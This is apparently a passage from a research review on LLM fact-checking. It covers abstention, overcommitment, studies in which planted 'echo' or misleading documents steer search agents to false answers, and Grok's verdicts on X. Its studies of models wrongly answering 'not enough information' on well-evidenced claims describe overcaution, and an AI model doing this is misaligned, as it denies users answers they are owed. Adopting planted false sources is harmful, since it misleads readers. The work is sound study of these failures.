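Removing the evidence on purpose gives a cleaner test of overcommitment, because nobody has to judge whether the evidence was insufficient. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving them only passages written for other claims. It also tested the models with the annotators' evidence mixed in with those passages.

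The small model that still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims was Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The 27-billion-parameter version reached a verdict on 21. Most of these verdicts (33 of 43 and 17 of 21) matched the ones the same model had reached when given the evidence. The models may have remembered the facts, or some of the supposedly unrelated passages may have been informative. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

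The researchers also built a more elaborate procedure, in which two model roles quote passages for or against a claim, a program checks that each quotation exists, and an auditor model decides what the quotation establishes. In at least one case, this procedure based its verdict on a plainly irrelevant passage. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage, written for a different fact check, said that a statement came from a prank website called React 365. Both roles quoted it as evidence against the claim. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the program's check. The 9-billion-parameter auditor accepted this reading, and the system issued the verdict "refuted". The single models declined to decide this claim.

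In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a claim from a set of sentences and name the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, up to four times. For example, if the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, a model that relies on its evidence should answer "not enough information" once the sentence that establishes this is deleted. Models often kept their verdict instead and cited another sentence that did not support it, or cited none.

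The test used only claims labelled "supported" or "refuted", so a model that keeps scoring well after the deletions is deciding without the evidence it first relied on. On the FEVER benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion, GPT-4o-mini 45% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25%. Some of this remaining accuracy is legitimate, because a document may contain a second sentence that settles the claim. After four deletions, when little such evidence should be left, the figures were 32%, 22% and 2%. Gemini's low figure shows that even among inexpensive models of 2025, not all keep deciding claims once the evidence is gone.

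Deng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop doing this. Each training claim appears twice. With all the sentences present, the model should give the correct label and cite the evidence. With the evidence removed, it should answer "not enough information" (NEI) and cite nothing. If *c* is the claim, *S* the full set of sentences and *E*\* the evidence, training minimises

loss = −log P(correct label, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log P(NEI, no citation | *c*, *S* without *E*\*)

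Each term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the answer it should give. The method therefore penalises a model that keeps its verdict after the evidence is removed, even if the verdict is true.

The second half of each pair is useful only if all the evidence has been removed. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could settle it. Deng and colleagues therefore used three other models to search for evidence the annotators had not marked, and removed each sentence that at least two of the models picked.

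After this training, the model kept less than 1% of its accuracy on FEVER once the researchers deleted the sentences it cited. The results were similar for claims about science, climate and COVID-19, even though the model had trained only on FEVER. On those claims, it kept between 4% and 8% of its accuracy after one deletion and none after four.

Ordinary training on complete evidence had the opposite effect. A Llama model trained that way kept 89% of its accuracy on FEVER after the first deletion, compared with 56% for the untrained model. The contrast is somewhat unfair to ordinary training because the researchers had excluded all claims labelled "not enough information" from their data. The only correct answers in that model's training were "supported" and "refuted", so the training did not teach it to abstain.

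### Calling sufficient evidence insufficient

A model could pass every test with missing evidence by always declining to decide, so we also need to know how often it declines when the evidence is sufficient.

The best figures come from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. Of its 300 claims, 255 are labelled something other than "not enough evidence" (105 supported, 105 refuted and 45 conflicting). The number of times a model wrongly answered "not enough information" on those 255 claims is its total number of such answers minus the correct ones.

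| Model | Wrongly answered "not enough information" (of 255 claims) | Decided with the evidence withheld (of 300 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 60 (24%) | 43 (14%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 103 (40%) | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 113 (44%) | 21 (7%) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 176 (69%) | Not tested |

The larger Qwen model overcommitted half as often as the smaller one when the evidence was missing, but it wrongly declined almost twice as often when the evidence was there. It answered "not enough information" on 59 of the 105 supported claims, where the evidence should have been enough. Its verdicts of "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting" were correct slightly more often (81% against 75%), but it gave so few of them that it was right on fewer claims overall (156 against 186).

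One of those claims was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and gave the sentence and the court, but not the men's names. The small model treated the missing names as a minor gap and answered "supported". The larger one answered "not enough information" because nothing connected these names to the event. That answer is defensible, since the instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, and a journalist who planned to name the men would need the names confirmed. But someone who read only "not enough information" would not learn that the attack and the sentence were well documented.

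These results do not show that larger models are generally more cautious. The researchers developed their instructions on the 9-billion-parameter model, ran all the models in a compressed form and switched off step-by-step reasoning. They also cite earlier work on question answering that found the reverse. In that work, large models tended to answer wrongly when the context was insufficient, while small ones abstained or erred even when it was sufficient.

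Xu's paper yields a much lower figure. Of the 100 one-sided claims, the panel called 79 "supported" or "refuted" and 17 "conflicting", which leaves about 4 that it called insufficient. For the four single models, the published numbers give only upper limits, ranging from roughly 8 to 17 in 100, because they don't separate claims wrongly called insufficient from claims where the model chose the wrong side.

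Both studies used AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' own evidence, so the difference between 4% and 69% must come mainly from the models, the instructions and the unrelated passages mixed in. How much each contributes is unknown, because no experiment here varied the instructions alone and counted false "unverifiable" verdicts. Agents overrating a poor search can't explain all of these verdicts, since the models here did no searching and many still answered "unverifiable" when given the evidence.

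One might expect the training method of Deng and colleagues to make this error more common. They write that it does not reduce accuracy, but they mostly compare the trained model with models that had no fact-checking training. Their tables allow a fairer comparison between two versions of Llama trained on the same improved evidence, one with the evidence-removed examples and one without.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without evidence-removed examples | Accuracy with them |
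|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 91.1% | 89.4% |
| Check-COVID | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.8% | 74.9% |

With all the evidence present, the method lowers scores slightly on three benchmarks and by ten points on the fourth. Every claim in the test was labelled "supported" or "refuted", so each extra error is either the opposite verdict or a false "not enough information". Deng and colleagues don't say which, but a false "not enough information" seems more likely, because the extra examples teach the model to give that answer.

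Climate-FEVER gives the model isolated sentences from several sources, while the other benchmarks give it coherent documents. A web-searching agent that reads selected passages from many pages is in a similar position, so the ten-point loss may be the better guide to how much this training would lower performance in practice.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a 2025 competition between fact-checking systems on that benchmark, scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting" label. The systems therefore handled these labels badly, but the scores don't show whether they used them too often or too rarely, so they give no good estimate of how often sufficient evidence was called insufficient. A confusion matrix, which counts every combination of correct label and given label, would show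 this directly.

The same paper mentions another sign of the error in a system where two models debated AVeriTeC claims and a third gave the verdict. The third model tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive, which the system's developers corrected by training it on artificial debates.

### Why silence should not count as refutation

The results of *LLMpedia* depend heavily on its rule that a source's silence never counts as refutation. In the study, gpt-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. A second model, gpt-4.1-nano, took up to ten factual claims from an article and compared them with the Wikipedia page on the same subject. The page supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and didn't settle 30.5%. If silence had counted as refutation, about 32% of the claims would have been judged false, even though the Wikipedia pages neither confirmed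 nor contradicted most of them.

The researchers needed separate labels because that difference was their main result. Some earlier tests of long texts sorted claims only into "supported" and "not supported", so a contradicted date of birth and an obscure but accurate detail would both count as "not supported".

*LLMpedia* calls the 30.5% "unverifiable", which is a stronger word than the method justifies. The checker searched by the subject's name and read one Wikipedia page, so the figure measures how often that page didn't settle a claim. A claim about an engineer's wartime work might be settled on the page about the agency that employed him, or in a book.

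A human annotator reviewed 99 of the checker's verdicts, 33 for each label. The annotator agreed with 29 to 31 of the 33 "insufficient" verdicts, so the checker seldom used that label when the page settled the claim. But the annotator judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so by that count at least 9 of the checker's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong. The rule evidently didn't prevent all unfounded refutations. These errors hardly affect the overall totals, because the checker labeled so few claims "refuted", but a reader who looks up a single claim and sees that label has reason to check it. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, since the annotator saw each verdict before judging it.

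### Sources with different dates

Xu's second test used 250 claims based on pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, so some passages were probably outdated, though not by design. For 100 of the claims, the model received one passage that supported the claim and one that refuted it, and the benchmark counted "conflicting" as the correct answer. The four single models judged 24% to 38% of these claims to be either supported or refuted.

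Some of those choices may have been right, because an edit may record a real change. Xu points this out and treats the test as an artificial stress test, because nobody counted how many of the conflicts are real updates. The scoring also depends only on the label, so a model that had good grounds for treating one passage as out of date gets the same mark as one that picked a passage at random.

Xu also describes work on facts that change over time, in which Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) found that larger models can say a fact may have changed and still give an answer that ignores that possibility. This resembles Xu's finding that two models could identify both sides of conflicting evidence and chose one anyway. It differs from wrongly blaming outdated data, where the model asserts that something changed without having checked. An agent could make both errors, warning that the staff figure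 for Calder Line may be old and then reporting it as current in the next sentence.

Strict rules about dates can also make a system abstain when the evidence refutes a claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* describes a claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence contained three figures, 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single models correctly answered "refuted". All six versions of the procedure with an auditor abstained. In the version the researchers describe, the auditor also found that the figures refuted the claim, and it dated the comparison to 2017–2020. A rule in the program then rejected the finding because the claim itself mentioned no period. The rule was meant to prevent comparisons between different years, but 24% would have been wrong for any plausible year.

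Many claims have no stated time period. One reader went through Xu's 20 trial claims without the evidence and found that 9 had no definite condition under which they would be true, 4 of them because they lacked a date. A model has to work out which period such a claim is about before it can judge whether an older source is outdated.

None of these experiments measures how often a model wrongly blames a disagreement on outdated data. They score only the final label, and a model can reach the right label with a false explanation. Measuring this error would require pairs of sources whose reason for disagreeing is already known. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) takes a step in this direction by separating outdated information from other causes of conflict. A test could give the model Calder Line's filing, which lists 310 staff, the company's later claim of 480, and a contract showing that an agency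 employs the other 170. If the model answered that the filing was out of date, its explanation would be wrong even if it reported both numbers correctly.

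## Experiments in which the model must find the evidence itself

When a fact-checking agent must find its own evidence, it starts with only the claim, and what it reads depends on its queries and when it stops searching. In the earliest tests of chatbots, the models did not search and relied on memory.

### Answers from memory

In May 2023, the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact tried ChatGPT on 40 claims that its reporters had already rated. *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* (Abels, 2023) reports that the chatbot matched PolitiFact's rating half the time. Its training data ended in September 2021, and it mentioned this in almost every answer. Occasionally it gave the cutoff as its reason for not rating a claim about an earlier event.

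ChatGPT was also inconsistent about missing evidence. PolitiFact had rated two quotations false, one attributed to Kamala Harris and one to the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, because there was no evidence that either woman had said them. ChatGPT found no record of either quotation, yet it called the first "categorically" false and declined to rate the second. In another test, it found no evidence for a statistic about overdose deaths while citing the study that the statistic came from.

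In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Professional fact-checkers had rated every claim. The models could not search and had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o was the most accurate and also declined to give a verdict most often.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct verdicts, as a share of all claims |
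|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

GPT-4o's accuracy and the percentage of claims it declined add up to more than 100, so the accuracy figures must leave out declined claims. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the percentage of all claims that each model judged correctly. This changes the ranking, and GPT-4o falls below GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama model. A model that declines many claims isn't necessarily accurate on the rest. Mixtral declined more than a third and did little better than chance on the others.

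GPT-4o was more accurate on claims made after its knowledge cutoff (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%), the opposite of what we would expect if the cutoff caused most errors. Saju and colleagues suggest that companies may have continued training the models after the official cutoff, that a new claim may concern an old event, and that the models' verdicts may depend partly on a claim's wording. Because these figures combine true and false claims, they don't show whether a model wrongly labels true claims about recent events as false. A model that labeled every recent claim false would still score well if most of the claims were false.

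### Adding a web search

*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested whether a search reduces both kinds of error, using 697 claims from news stories that GPT-4o had written. The prompts for the stories contained deliberate errors, such as the wrong date for a tennis final, so most of the claims were false. GPT-4o first judged each claim from memory. The researchers then used the claim itself as a Google query and gave the model up to five short text extracts from the results. They established the right answers with their own web searches.

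With search, GPT-4o left 16% of claims undecided, down from 45%, but got 13% wrong, up from 4.7%. Its results differed greatly between true and false claims.

| GPT-4o's answer | 165 true claims, from memory | 165 true claims, with search | 532 false claims, from memory | 532 false claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 143 | 112 | 206 | 381 |
| Wrong verdict | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
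| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

All of the improvement came from false claims. Searching made the model worse on true claims. It rejected or left open 22 of the 165 true claims (13%) when it answered from memory, and 53 (32%) when it used search.

Yao and colleagues attribute 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. They don't break these causes down by whether the claim was true or false. A plausible explanation for the errors on true claims is that GPT-4o had learned many of the facts in training but gave too much weight to extracts that did not mention them. The search was also crude by present standards, because the model could not reword the query or open a page.

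For 114 claims, Google returned no results. GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. Yao and colleagues think the layout of the instructions may have encouraged this, because an empty list followed the line introducing the search extracts, and the model may have taken that as a sign that the claim was false. Guessing "false" works well when 76% of the claims are false, and always doing so would have beaten GPT-4o with search, which was right on 71%. In a newsroom where most incoming reports are true, the same guess would lead the model to reject true reports whenever the search failed.

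Without search, GPT-4o failed on 80% of the claims from local news stories and 39% of those from national or international ones, counting wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and correct verdicts with bad reasons as failures. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contain less about local events. Timing may also matter. One of their national examples is the opening date of the 2024 Paris Olympics, which was public long in advance, and one of their local examples is the park in Watertown, Massachusetts, where a free rave would take place that July. GPT-4o's training data officially ended in October 2023, so they were unlikely to include the rave's location.

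*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that compared the effects of memory, reasoning, web search and selected evidence. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information".

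The test uses macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for the six ratings, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of claims given a rating that deserved it with the share of claims deserving that rating that received it. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary by the lead researcher's university, Stanford, reports that models built for step-by-step reasoning gained 0.06 on average. Web search moderately improved OpenAI's models, while Google's models rarely found relevant sources. PolitiFact's own articles about the claims were on the web throughout.

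The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information rather than reasoning about it.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's rating. A model that picked out the right summary could copy the answer. When researchers supply evidence without a rating, as in the AVeriTeC experiments, some models call sufficient evidence insufficient. A database of finished fact checks also can't help with a claim that nobody has checked, such as the one about the Calder Line ferry.

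PolitiFact had rated every claim, so "not enough information" was never the expected answer. When a model with web search chose that label, it was usually making the false "unverifiable" error, because an article settling the claim was online. The F1 scores don't show how often this happened, because DeVerna and colleagues excluded the label from the average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer search agents may do considerably better.

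### When an easy answer ends the search

Newer agents write their own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again, so they can recover from a bad first search if they keep searching. Suppose eight websites paraphrase Calder Line's press release, while the inspector's report appears only in the port register. An agent may treat the eight pages as eight confirmations and never open the register.

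*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) reproduced this situation with 1,114 questions that require linking at least two Wikipedia articles. One passage, the primary evidence, states the answer. The agents could search a collection of 21 million passages up to four times and saw three results per search. The researchers then left the primary evidence in place and added one, three or eight "echoes", short paraphrased passages that assert the same wrong answer without support.

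A single echo made agents switch to the wrong answer on 29% to 48% of the questions they had answered correctly. With eight echoes, the range was 58% to 66%. These figures cover three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, and Search-R1, a version of it trained to search. The largest Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, was no more resistant than the one with 7 billion. The agents had answered only 17% to 26% of the questions correctly before the researchers added any echoes, so the switching rates are based on a minority of the questions.

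Search-R1 also searched less when there were echoes, making about 2.5 searches per question in the original collection and 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false. It apparently stopped once a passage stated an answer, whether or not the passage supported it. Of the questions it could originally answer, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model retrieved the primary evidence for 53% with one echo and 20% with eight.

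Agents usually resisted the echoes when they retrieved the primary evidence. With eight echoes present, they gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time when they had the evidence and 70% to 85% of the time when they didn't. Yang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies mainly in the search. The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, because questions whose evidence is easy to find may also be easier in other ways. Forcing Search-R1 to search more barely helped. It made 3.2 searches per question and still switched to the false answer 56% of the time, so extra searches are of little use if the agent keeps searching for the same thing.

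This failure can occur without repetition. For *DRNoise*, Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks in which the agent must work out an answer from records, as an analyst does in due diligence. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can find the answer, Brindle Components, by combining a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same answer, and no single record states it. The researchers then added one trade publication article that names a different supplier.

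GPT-5.4 solved 82% of the tasks without the false article and 16% with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best but still fell from 96% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 89% to 1%. These models are much newer and stronger than those in *EchoSpec*, so the weakness is not limited to small or old models. In most of the new errors, the model gave the false answer from the added article.

In a run that the researchers analysed more closely, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one relevant true record in all 100 tasks. But with the false document present, it made an average of 4.5 searches, down from 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks, down from 45. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model all the records, it solved every task without the false document and 91 with it. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in *EchoSpec*, because the researchers controlled whether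 the model had the records. Misjudgement still plays some part. In two of three failed runs that the researchers examined in detail, the agent had already retrieved records that contradicted its answer.

A larger search budget may not solve the problem. To disprove Calder Line's press release, an agent might have to find out which ships the company owns, locate the port register, open the scanned report and read the result. Suppose there is a probability *s* that it stops before each of *m* such steps and repeats the press release. The probability of a false answer is then

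P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of four steps, the chance that it stops at one of them is 59%. Allowing 100 searches instead of 10 makes no difference, because the agent has already stopped. Nie and colleagues derived the formula behind this figure as a worst case for an agent that would solve every task without the false document. They did not fit the formula to their results.

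Asking GPT-5.4 in general terms to verify the evidence raised its score with the false document from 12 to 28 tasks out of 100. Telling it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 64 or 67, although the researchers wrote these instructions knowing what the trap was. The agent adopted the false claim 54% of the time when it was presented as an anonymous forum post, compared with 84% for the trade article. Presenting the claim as an official audit report had almost the same effect as the trade article.

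An answer counts as correct only if it matches the one derived from the records. This is a drawback for studying mixed evidence, because an agent that reported the disagreement and declined to choose would get the same score as one that repeated the false article.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested "deep research" agents, which plan an investigation, search repeatedly and write a long report. One misleading document raised the share of reports endorsing its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered. When asked to verify each document on its own, five models with search each classified every document as misleading. Three of those five also powered the agents that adopted the false conclusions. Like two of the models in Xu's test, these three could recognise a problem when asked about it directly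 and still ignore it in the main task.

An agent can also reach a one-sided conclusion even when no source is false. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that what an agent finds early influences its later queries, which documents it chooses and when it stops searching. They tested this on 200 questions from systematic reviews. Each question had a fixed set of studies, each scored from −1 to 1 for which side it supported and how strongly. Changing only the order of the search results, from supporting studies first to opposing studies first, moved the average score of the studies an agent read by 0.24.

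A report based on such a search may miss a disagreement even if it cites every source correctly, because the agent has read mostly one side. Xiao and colleagues estimate the balance of the whole set by predicting the scores of unread studies and giving more weight to studies that the agent was unlikely to open. This reduced the effect of the order to 0.15. The method requires a complete list of the available documents and a log of the agent's selection probabilities, so someone reading a commercial chatbot's report could not apply it.

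### Abstention that barely tracks missing evidence

An agent should answer when it finds the primary evidence and decline when it can't. To test whether agents do this, Yang and colleagues deleted the passage stating the answer, then repeatedly searched the collection for other passages that revealed it and removed those too. In their main comparison, every model declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact.

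| Agent | Abstained with the evidence deleted | Abstained with the evidence intact |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, told that it may abstain | 36.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with a debate about the retrieved passages | 84.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after EchoSpec training | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after EchoSpec training | 52.5% | 25.0% |

Search-R1 makes both kinds of error. It answers 63% of questions whose answers are no longer in the collection (overcommitment) and declines to answer 30% of those whose answers are still there. A user can therefore infer very little about the evidence from its abstentions. If half of all questions lack evidence, an abstention by Search-R1 raises the probability that the question lacks evidence from 0.5 to only 0.55. An abstention by the trained Llama model raises it to 0.68.

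A generally more cautious agent answers fewer questions that lack evidence, but it also declines more questions that have an answer. Making it less cautious has the reverse effect. With its original instructions, which don't mention abstention, Search-R1 abstained on only 0.2% of the questions with deleted evidence. The debate procedure in the second row, where a model argues over the retrieved passages before answering, usually declines when evidence is missing, but it also declines three quarters of the questions that have an answer.

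Not all abstentions with intact evidence are misjudgements, because the agent may have failed to retrieve the passage. The table doesn't separate these cases.

None of the four 2026 studies was designed to measure how often an agent wrongly calls a claim "unverifiable" after searching for sources itself. The nearest figure is Search-R1's 30.2%, but it comes from a small model that searched Wikipedia to answer questions rather than check claims. The 2025 news experiment did use claims, and GPT-4o with search left 29 of 165 true ones (18%) undecided, but it is an older model and could read only short extracts. Neither figure can be used as the error rate of a current commercial agent.

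*EchoSpec* shows how training can remove abstention. Search-R1's training method gives the agent a point if its answer exactly matches the expected one and nothing otherwise, and every training question has an answer. Yang and colleagues applied this method to a Qwen model that initially abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs, even though the instructions still allowed abstention. This experiment directly supports Kalai and colleagues' argument that scoring "I don't know" the same as a mistake teaches models to guess.

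The EchoSpec method tries to correct this. A larger model first solves practice questions with the help of a hint that names the articles to follow. The researchers remove the hint and train the smaller agent to imitate the successful searches. The agent then practises on altered collections, some containing echoes and some with the evidence deleted, under a new scoring rule:

- 1 point for a correct answer after retrieving the primary evidence, or for abstaining when the evidence is gone
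- 0.25 points for a correct answer without having retrieved that evidence
- 0 points for abstaining when the answer was available
- a loss of *λ* points for a wrong answer, with *λ* set to 0.1

The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the relevant passages, whatever it then answers. This encourages it to keep searching without pushing it towards either answering or abstaining.

A common training procedure compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences between their scores by the spread of the scores. EchoSpec leaves out the division, which would have made the size of the penalty irrelevant whenever every attempt is either an abstention (0) or a wrong answer (−*λ*). In that case, both the differences and the spread are proportional to *λ*, so *λ* cancels out and a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 10. When Yang and colleagues tried the procedure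 with the division, the agent was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Training can therefore produce too much abstention as well as too much guessing, and a small technical choice may determine which.

After the full training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the false answer on 29% of questions with eight echoes, down from 59%. It found the primary evidence for 26% of all the questions, up from 7%. Its accuracy with eight echoes was still only 17%. It also began to abstain occasionally when the researchers edited the primary passage to state a different answer, because the passage conflicted with its memory. A fact-checking agent that did the same could call a well-documented recent change unverifiable.

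The scoring rule also sets a very low standard for answering. As in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, the size of the penalty determines how sure the agent must be for answering to raise its expected score. With a penalty (*λ*) of 0.1, the threshold is about 9% when the agent has the primary evidence, so it gains by giving an answer that is 90% likely to be wrong. Without the primary evidence, the threshold is only 29%. A newsroom's 80% standard requires a penalty of 4, but Yang and colleagues report results only for penalties up to 0.2. Over that range, abstention on questions whose evidence had been deleted rose from 31% to 45%, while accuracy in the unaltered collection fell from 25% to 21%.

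## Measurements of fact-checking chatbots in public use

Researchers who study chatbots in public use can observe which claims people actually doubt and what answers they get. But they cannot remove the decisive source or plant a false one, and usually nobody has established whether the claim is true.

Much of this research concerns X (formerly Twitter) because the exchanges there are public. A user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, posts an answer underneath. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on all subjects from March to May 2025. In 17.8% of them, the user wanted a claim verified. About three quarters of the users called on Grok only once, and most answers reached a small audience.

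### Grok's verdicts on doubted posts

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) counted how often Grok judged posts true or false when X users asked it to check them. They started with 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". When they collected the conversations in August, 11.5% of the questioned posts were no longer available. They also excluded posts that were themselves replies, because they wanted to compare Grok with Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, which rarely covers replies. That left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts.

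They recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of these requests. The missing answers aren't necessarily refusals, since the researchers never looked for a reply to some of the requests. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then sorted the answers into four kinds. Counting each post once gives these shares for the 24,439 posts with an answer:

| Grok's verdict | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
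| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined | 2.1% |

Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. If those verdicts are roughly right, people on X question true posts about as often as false ones. The real share of true posts may be somewhat lower, because users may be more likely to delete their own posts when they are false. Some users were mocking the poster rather than asking a question, but leaving out the requests that Claude considered insincere raises the share only to 53.2%.

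Professional fact-checkers publish far fewer "true" verdicts. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of the published checks from 39 organisations had this verdict. Tests that take their claims from such organisations, such as AVeriTeC, therefore probably contain too few true claims to represent what people on X ask about.

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. A reader told that "reports confirm this" can't know whether Grok found the inspector's report on the *Maren*, eight copies of a press release, or nothing. Grok was also occasionally inconsistent, answering "true" to one request and "false" to another for 233 posts.

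The "declined" category, which includes answers in which Grok wrote that it could not verify the claim, has a very low rate of 2.1%, but this may be an underestimate. Two people sorted 100 of the answers, and one placed 7 in this category and the other 6, while Claude placed only 1 there. The sample is small, but it suggests that Grok declined several times as often as the table shows.

### Whether mixed verdicts hide true claims

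The "mixed" category could contain many more false "unverifiable" verdicts, because Claude's instructions defined it to include partial and non-committal answers. It covers both answers saying that the evidence supports both sides and answers saying that the pages consulted do not settle the claim.

Wack and Warren used a second model, Sonar from the AI search company Perplexity, to check 600 requests, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts. Sonar searched the web and judged each post's central claim without seeing Grok's answer. Among the 200 posts with mixed verdicts from Grok, Sonar rated 100 accurate, 67 inaccurate and 3 mixed, and could not resolve the other 30. So of the 167 claims it could settle either way, it rated 60% accurate.

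This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Grok hedges on many true claims that a web search could settle. The reference is another model, Perplexity's, which might be wrong where Grok was right to hesitate. Among the claims it could resolve, Perplexity's model also disagreed with 16% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 20% of its "false" verdicts, and nobody checked which model was right. Perplexity's model probably also had more to read, because Grok typically answered within a minute, often about breaking news, whereas the researchers collected the posts months later.

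The two models also had different tasks. Perplexity's model had instructions to judge only the central claim and to overlook loose wording and missing context. Suppose a post in July says the *Maren* failed an inspection in May but leaves out that the ship passed in June after repairs. If Grok called the post mixed because of that omission and Perplexity's model called its central claim accurate, both verdicts would be fair.

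The coding of "mixed" was also less reliable than the coding of "true" and "false". Across all four categories, the two people who sorted the 100 answers agreed with each other on 84% and with Claude on 74%. When both coders in a pair had chosen either "true" or "false", they agreed on at least 95%. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer was mixed. Claude put 21 answers in that category, and the two people put 14 and 19. A human reader would therefore read some of the Grok verdicts coded as mixed as "true" with a caveat.

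Even if Perplexity's judgements are correct, they don't show that Grok hedges mainly on true claims. The next table roughly estimates how Grok treated accurate and inaccurate posts. It weights the three groups of 200 by how common each verdict was among all the posts, and leaves out declined requests and claims that Perplexity's model judged neither accurate nor inaccurate.

| Perplexity's judgement | Grok: true | Grok: mixed | Grok: false |
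|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Inaccurate | 14% | 17% | 69% |

Grok gave mixed verdicts almost as often on inaccurate posts as on accurate ones, and the difference could be due to chance. By this estimate, Grok rated 21% of accurate posts mixed and 15% false, so more than a third did not get a "true" verdict. In the table of errors at the start, the false verdicts would count as the wrong way round, and the mixed ones may belong in the "cannot be checked" column.

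### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared chatbots with human experts rather than with a second model. They collected English-language fact-checking requests made on X to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025, then hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the questioned posts. They also ran an experiment on readers' beliefs.

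The figures have changed as the researchers revised the paper. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported almost 1.4 million requests, based on an early draft. Wack and Warren cite the fifth and latest version, dated September 2026 and retitled *Fact-checking using AI*. The table compares its figures with those of an earlier version.

| | Earlier version | Version of September 2026 |
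|---|---|---|
| Requests to the two bots | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the earlier version, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than they agreed with one another. In the latest version, which uses a larger sample, the gap is 1.4 percentage points, too small to mean much with only 188 posts. The larger sample therefore barely supports the earlier finding.

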